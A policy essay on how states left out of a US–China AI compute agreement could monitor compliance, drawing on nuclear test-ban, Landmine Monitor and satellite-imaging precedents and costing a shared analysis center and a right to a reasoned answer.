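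Some critics also argue that exposure feeds arms races. American officials and members of Congress did use the Chinese silos to argue for new weapons. However, the Pentagon had its own intelligence and had been warning about China's plans before the researchers published. It would probably have wanted the same weapons without their work, although it would have found the case harder to make in public. The researchers also gave opponents of an arms race the same facts, including the uncertainty about how many silos would ever hold missiles.

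An AI agreement carries a similar risk. If outsiders found that China had built more AI compute than it had promised, American companies could cite the finding as a reason to abandon their own limits. An excluded state that wanted restraint from both sides might then regret the publicity. But if only Washington knew, it could still leave the agreement, and other states would have no way to judge its reasons.

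### What gave exposure its force

In the cases where exposure had consequences, a binding rule was already in place. Iran had to account for its nuclear material, European governments had to prevent torture, and xAI had to obey the Clean Air Act. The rules only had to be definite enough for someone with authority to settle disputes about them. Iran could argue that it had not yet needed to declare Natanz, and xAI could point to a state regulator's letter. China was not bound by any comparable rule on silos.

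Somebody also had the right to open a case, and could then get evidence that the original researchers lacked. IAEA inspectors took swabs at Natanz. The European court asked governments for documents and could hold a refusal against them. The Southaven lawsuit led to filings that gave the public more information about the turbines. The outside evidence had to be good enough to open a case, but it did not have to prove everything.

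The party under scrutiny had something to lose as well. Iran wanted to avoid sanctions, and Poland could not easily ignore a European court whose authority it had accepted. xAI needed permits and could not move a finished data center out of a court's jurisdiction. The United States lost some goodwill over the detention flights, but European institutions did not have enough leverage to make it hand over its officials.

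A foreign state outside an AI agreement could often supply the evidence, but it would have no right under the agreement to open a case, no inspectors to send and no court that the members had to obey. A small country would also have few ways to put pressure on the United States or China if they refused.

It could look for allies inside the leading powers, as NRDC did when its work in Kazakhstan helped persuade the House of Representatives to vote for a testing moratorium. In the United States, residents, reporters and members of Congress can use a foreign researcher's findings. Their counterparts in China are much less able to do so, so this approach would again put more pressure on the more open country.

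Local allies also have their own aims. Mississippi has already approved 41 permanent turbines for Southaven, totaling 1.2 GW. If the NAACP wins, its members may get cleaner air and xAI may pay a large fine. xAI could then keep training models at Colossus 2 with electricity from fully permitted turbines, and the residents would have no reason to ask how large those models were.

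## What arrangement would give excluded states dependable monitoring?

Excluded states cannot count on people living near a data center to ask about the models inside it. They would also need evidence every year, not only when a journalist or campaign group took an interest. Researchers have written detailed plans for verifying AI agreements, but they designed them mostly for the agreements' members.

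### Outside evidence in plans for AI agreements

Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, members must check that declared computing matches its description and that nobody is secretly computing on a large scale. The proposal has six layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Open sources only supplement these layers. Five of the six depend on a member's chips or staff, and the sixth needs a capable intelligence service, so most excluded states could use none of them without help.

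Scher and Thiergart trust chip tracking more than searches for secret data centers. Hidden sites may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at training one model across many scattered sites. The chips, by contrast, come from a few companies.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Six include satellite surveillance, which they class as a way of finding hidden facilities. Six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, and five include both. Under a plan with both, satellite images would mainly help members decide where to send inspectors. They add that members who tracked every new chip would need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement began. Outside evidence would be especially useful then, because anyone could compare a public database of data centers with the members' first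 declarations.

Much depends on who may request an inspection and who sees the result. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an account of how the United States and China would check each other. In an agreement between two countries, presumably only those two could send inspectors, and both would want to keep the findings confidential. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave institutions and sovereignty aside. Non-members appear in their comparison only in a measure restricting non-members' access to cloud computing, which treats them as a possible loophole rather than as observers.

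### The test-ban network

The test-ban treaty's International Monitoring System serves states without their own satellites and sensors much better. Its stations record shock waves in the ground and sound waves in the oceans and air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025, the treaty organisation had certified 293 of 321 planned stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations send their data to Vienna for analysis. All 188 countries that have signed the treaty, including Eswatini and the United States, are entitled to the same raw data and analysis, according to CTBTO (2026), and they learn the place, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected explosion within hours.

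The network has worked this way for decades, although the treaty is still not in force. Excluded states could likewise start monitoring before an AI treaty is finished.

The organisation's budget is $139.3 million for each of 2025 and 2026, counting each euro as a dollar. The signatories pay fixed shares, but not always on time. By the end of 2025 the organisation had collected about 84 per cent of that year's contributions, down from about 95 per cent a year earlier, and only 104 states had paid in full.

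A right to data is also of little use to a government that has nobody to analyse it. Since 2022 the organisation has helped 17 countries set up or revive national data centers, and in 2025 it installed equipment in Djibouti, Eswatini, the Gambia, Solomon Islands and Yemen. Independent researchers get less, and at the end of 2025 only 60 people in 13 countries had contracts with the organisation that let them use selected data for science free of charge.

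The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, but it depends on the countries that host its stations. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations stopped sending data for days.

The network also could not settle the American accusation that China tested a weapon in 2020. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, notes that China denied the charge without commenting on the two small seismic events that the network had recorded. The treaty is not yet in force. If it were, a party would have to answer another party's request for clarification within 48 hours. Any party could also request an inspection, which would go ahead if 30 of the 51 governments on the executive council agreed.

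### The Landmine Monitor

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits antipersonnel mines, has no inspectorate, and its parties report on themselves every year. In 1998 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of groups now active in more than 100 countries, began checking on them. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls this work the treaty's "de facto monitoring regime", though the ICBL has no power to inspect.

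More than a dozen researchers covering over 30 countries contribute to the report. They gather public information on who uses, makes and stockpiles mines, and sometimes visit affected areas, but do not report from war zones. Members of a committee of five non-governmental organisations review the text. The campaign publishes everything online and invites governments to send corrections. Because the researchers need nobody's permission, they also cover countries that never joined the treaty, including the United States, China and Russia.

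The timing helps the report reach diplomats. The campaign released the 2025 edition on the opening day of the annual meeting in Geneva for the treaty's 166 member states (ICBL-CMC, 2025). A UN disarmament research institute hosted the launch (UN News, 2025). The campaign also speaks at the meeting, as it did that week with its *Statement on International Cooperation and Assistance* (ICBL-CMC, 2025).

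But the campaign cannot require a government to reply. Under the treaty, one party can ask another for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other then has 28 days to answer. Only states have this right, so the campaign needs a sympathetic government to take up its findings.

Nine governments, the Holy See and private donors paid for the 2025 edition. According to the report, the American money could support research on subjects such as contamination, casualties and clearance, but not on which governments were using or producing mines. After cuts to mine clearance and help for victims in 2025, ICBL urged donors to keep funding civil society research and advocacy as well.

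The Landmine Monitor has appeared every year since 1999, an impressive record for a report with no official role, but it has not stopped governments that want mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty banning them. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people that year, the highest total since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use and production. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign against landmines, so it is not an outside judge of the treaty.

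### Making sites easier to see from space

States could also help outsiders monitor them. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, propose this for nuclear weapons and call it "cooperative technical means". Under older agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, while this plan would have each side make its weapons easier to count.

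For example, the United States could choose a few Russian silos, and Russia would have to open their doors during an agreed period while a satellite passed overhead. Russia could cover any part of the interior not relevant to the agreement. The two countries could also put codes on mobile launchers and give notice before a submarine left an underground base. A joint commission would deal with technical disputes.

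Commercial images would let either government publish evidence of a violation without revealing how good its spy satellites are. A third country could buy images too, but it would see less than a government with spy satellites. Morić and Korda examined a 30-centimetre commercial image of a submarine with its hatches open and could not tell whether the five bumps inside were missile canisters or protective seals. An American government image that President Trump published in 2019 was about three times as sharp.

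Two American foundations, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the MacArthur Foundation, supported the study. Under Morić and Korda's proposal, the participating governments would use their own satellites or buy images, without a separate agency. Nobody has tried the full scheme. Its nearest precedent is SALT II, an American-Soviet treaty signed in 1979 that the US Senate never approved. Both countries followed it until 1986, checking compliance with satellites and other intelligence instead of on-site inspections.

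Members of an AI agreement could promise to leave their data centers' cooling equipment and substations uncovered. They could also announce when they were about to roof a new building. The Federation of American Scientists notes that images taken during construction might show how many rows of computer racks a hall will hold. An announcement would give outsiders time to order a sharp picture, as opening a silo door would.

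Members should also promise not to ask satellite companies to withhold images of declared sites. The US government's requests in 2026 showed how easily a government can interrupt the supply of images, and members would lose nothing by making this promise.

### Four options for excluded states

Excluded states could combine parts of all three models. The costs below are rough estimates for a group watching about 100 known data centers.

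| Option | What it adds | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buying images together | Information | $90,000–1.8 million |
| A shared analysis center | Information from analysts whom excluded states choose, and precise questions for members | $6 million for 30 staff |
| Free public data | Information that journalists, courts and legislators can use to demand answers | Little more, apart from wider image licences |
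| A right to a reasoned answer | A duty to answer, and grounds for a consequence if the answer is poor | Mostly staff time |

The Federation gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. If each site covers five square kilometres, one set of images for 100 sites would cost $7,500 at $15 per square kilometre, or $150,000 at $300. Monthly sets would cost twelve times as much, which at the higher price is $1.8 million a year. Split among twenty governments, that would be only $90,000 each, though urgent orders and minimum order sizes would raise the bill.

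Buying sharp images to search for unknown sites would be far more expensive. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so one complete set of images would cost $144 million even at the lowest price, slightly more than the test-ban organisation's annual budget. The group would therefore have to limit its purchases to places it already suspected. It should use suppliers in several countries and insist on contracts that let all its members see the images.

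#### A center of their own

The $6 million estimate for an analysis center is based on an assumed cost of $200,000 for each of 30 employees, including office space and equipment. Including the images, the operation would cost less than 6 per cent of the test-ban organisation's budget. Unlike the agency that France proposed in 1978, the center would not need its own satellites.

Finding the right staff may be harder than paying them. Even at the test-ban organisation, which recruits worldwide, 38.5 per cent of professional staff come from North America and Western Europe, while 14 per cent come from Africa and 10 per cent from Latin America and the Caribbean. A centre for excluded states would want a different balance, and would probably have to train many of its own analysts. It could put small teams in cities such as Nairobi, Brasília and Jakarta, and have two teams measure each important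 site separately before comparing results.

The center could publish its estimates for free, as the Landmine Monitor does, but leave out details that would mainly help an attacker. Public data would let critics check its work. A closed service for governments might attract more members, because some would prefer not to criticize Washington or Beijing openly, but it would be less likely to embarrass either into replying.

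#### A right to an answer

Excluded states could start buying satellite images, hiring analysts and publishing their findings without the leading AI powers' permission. They would need the consent of the agreement's members for a right to have the members respond to those findings. They should demand that right while the agreement is still being negotiated and the members want something from them, such as a promise not to develop frontier AI.

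Suppose an agreement limited each site to 500 MW, and the center found one with enough cooling for about 900 MW. The center would submit its images and calculations, and the member would have perhaps 28 days to respond, as under the Mine Ban Treaty. A bare denial would not count as an answer. The member might produce a permit, show that much of the cooling was spare, or let a neutral expert look inside. The center would publish the finding and the reply together. To discourage frivolous complaints, the agreement could require at least five excluded states to support each one.

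If the reply did not address the evidence, the excluded states could ask the agreement's own inspectors to visit, and would be entitled to a summary of the result. The inspectors could protect trade secrets by reporting only whether the site was within the limit. This would let excluded states start an inspection without getting access to anyone's models or code.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could not provide this monitoring under its present mandate. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Its annual report is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel has no power to inspect a data center, investigate a state or demand a reply. It could still help by reviewing the methods that monitors use, such as estimating computing power from cooling equipment,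 because its mandate allows it to assess published research.

### Bias, disputed findings and silence

A new center could easily depend on the countries it was watching. The test-ban organisation bases its members' payments on the UN scale, which makes the United States and China the largest contributors. This is reasonable for a body that serves nearly every country, but a center for excluded states should take no money from either. It should also refuse grants that rule out subjects, as the American grant to the Landmine Monitor did. If twenty governments paid equal shares, none would provide more than 5 per cent of the budget, and a year's spending in reserve would protect the center from late payments.

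Excluded states have loyalties too, since some depend on American military protection or Chinese loans, and some host data centers for the companies the center would be watching. The center could limit the influence of these ties by photographing all sites above a certain size on the same schedule and publishing the date of each photograph, even when it found nothing unusual. Readers could then see whether it was neglecting one country. This would not help with undiscovered sites, which are probably more numerous in China.

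Even good measurements can lead to arguments about whether anyone has broken the rules. The physicist Allan Krass warned in a 1985 book for SIPRI that people cannot judge evidence of a violation apart from the political atmosphere. The test-ban organization deals with this by supplying data and analysis and leaving the verdict to governments. An AI monitoring center should probably do the same.

A clear counting rule would leave less to argue about. The New START treaty counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many it could carry. An AI agreement could count every data center at the full capacity of its cooling equipment, so outsiders would not have to guess how many racks were empty. The rule would give too high a figure for sites with spare cooling, which Google's Omaha data center seems to have. An owner who objected could ask for a lower figure if it let inspectors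 confirm that figure.

Members might refuse to reply. Morić and Korda argue that inspections rarely uncover direct violations, and that a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better sign that something is wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate with its checks as itself a breach. If that rule covered questions from excluded states, those states would only have to prove that they had presented serious evidence and received no proper answer, not that a site was over the limit.

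A member may have an innocent reason for not answering, such as a company's fear of revealing its designs, so members should be able to answer confidentially to a neutral expert, but they should still have to answer. A formal finding that a member has failed to reply will matter only if it has consequences. The excluded states could suspend their own promises, although that would be a weak threat from a country that cannot build frontier AI. A country that hosts a member's data centers could do more, for example by refusing to approve new ones until the member answers.
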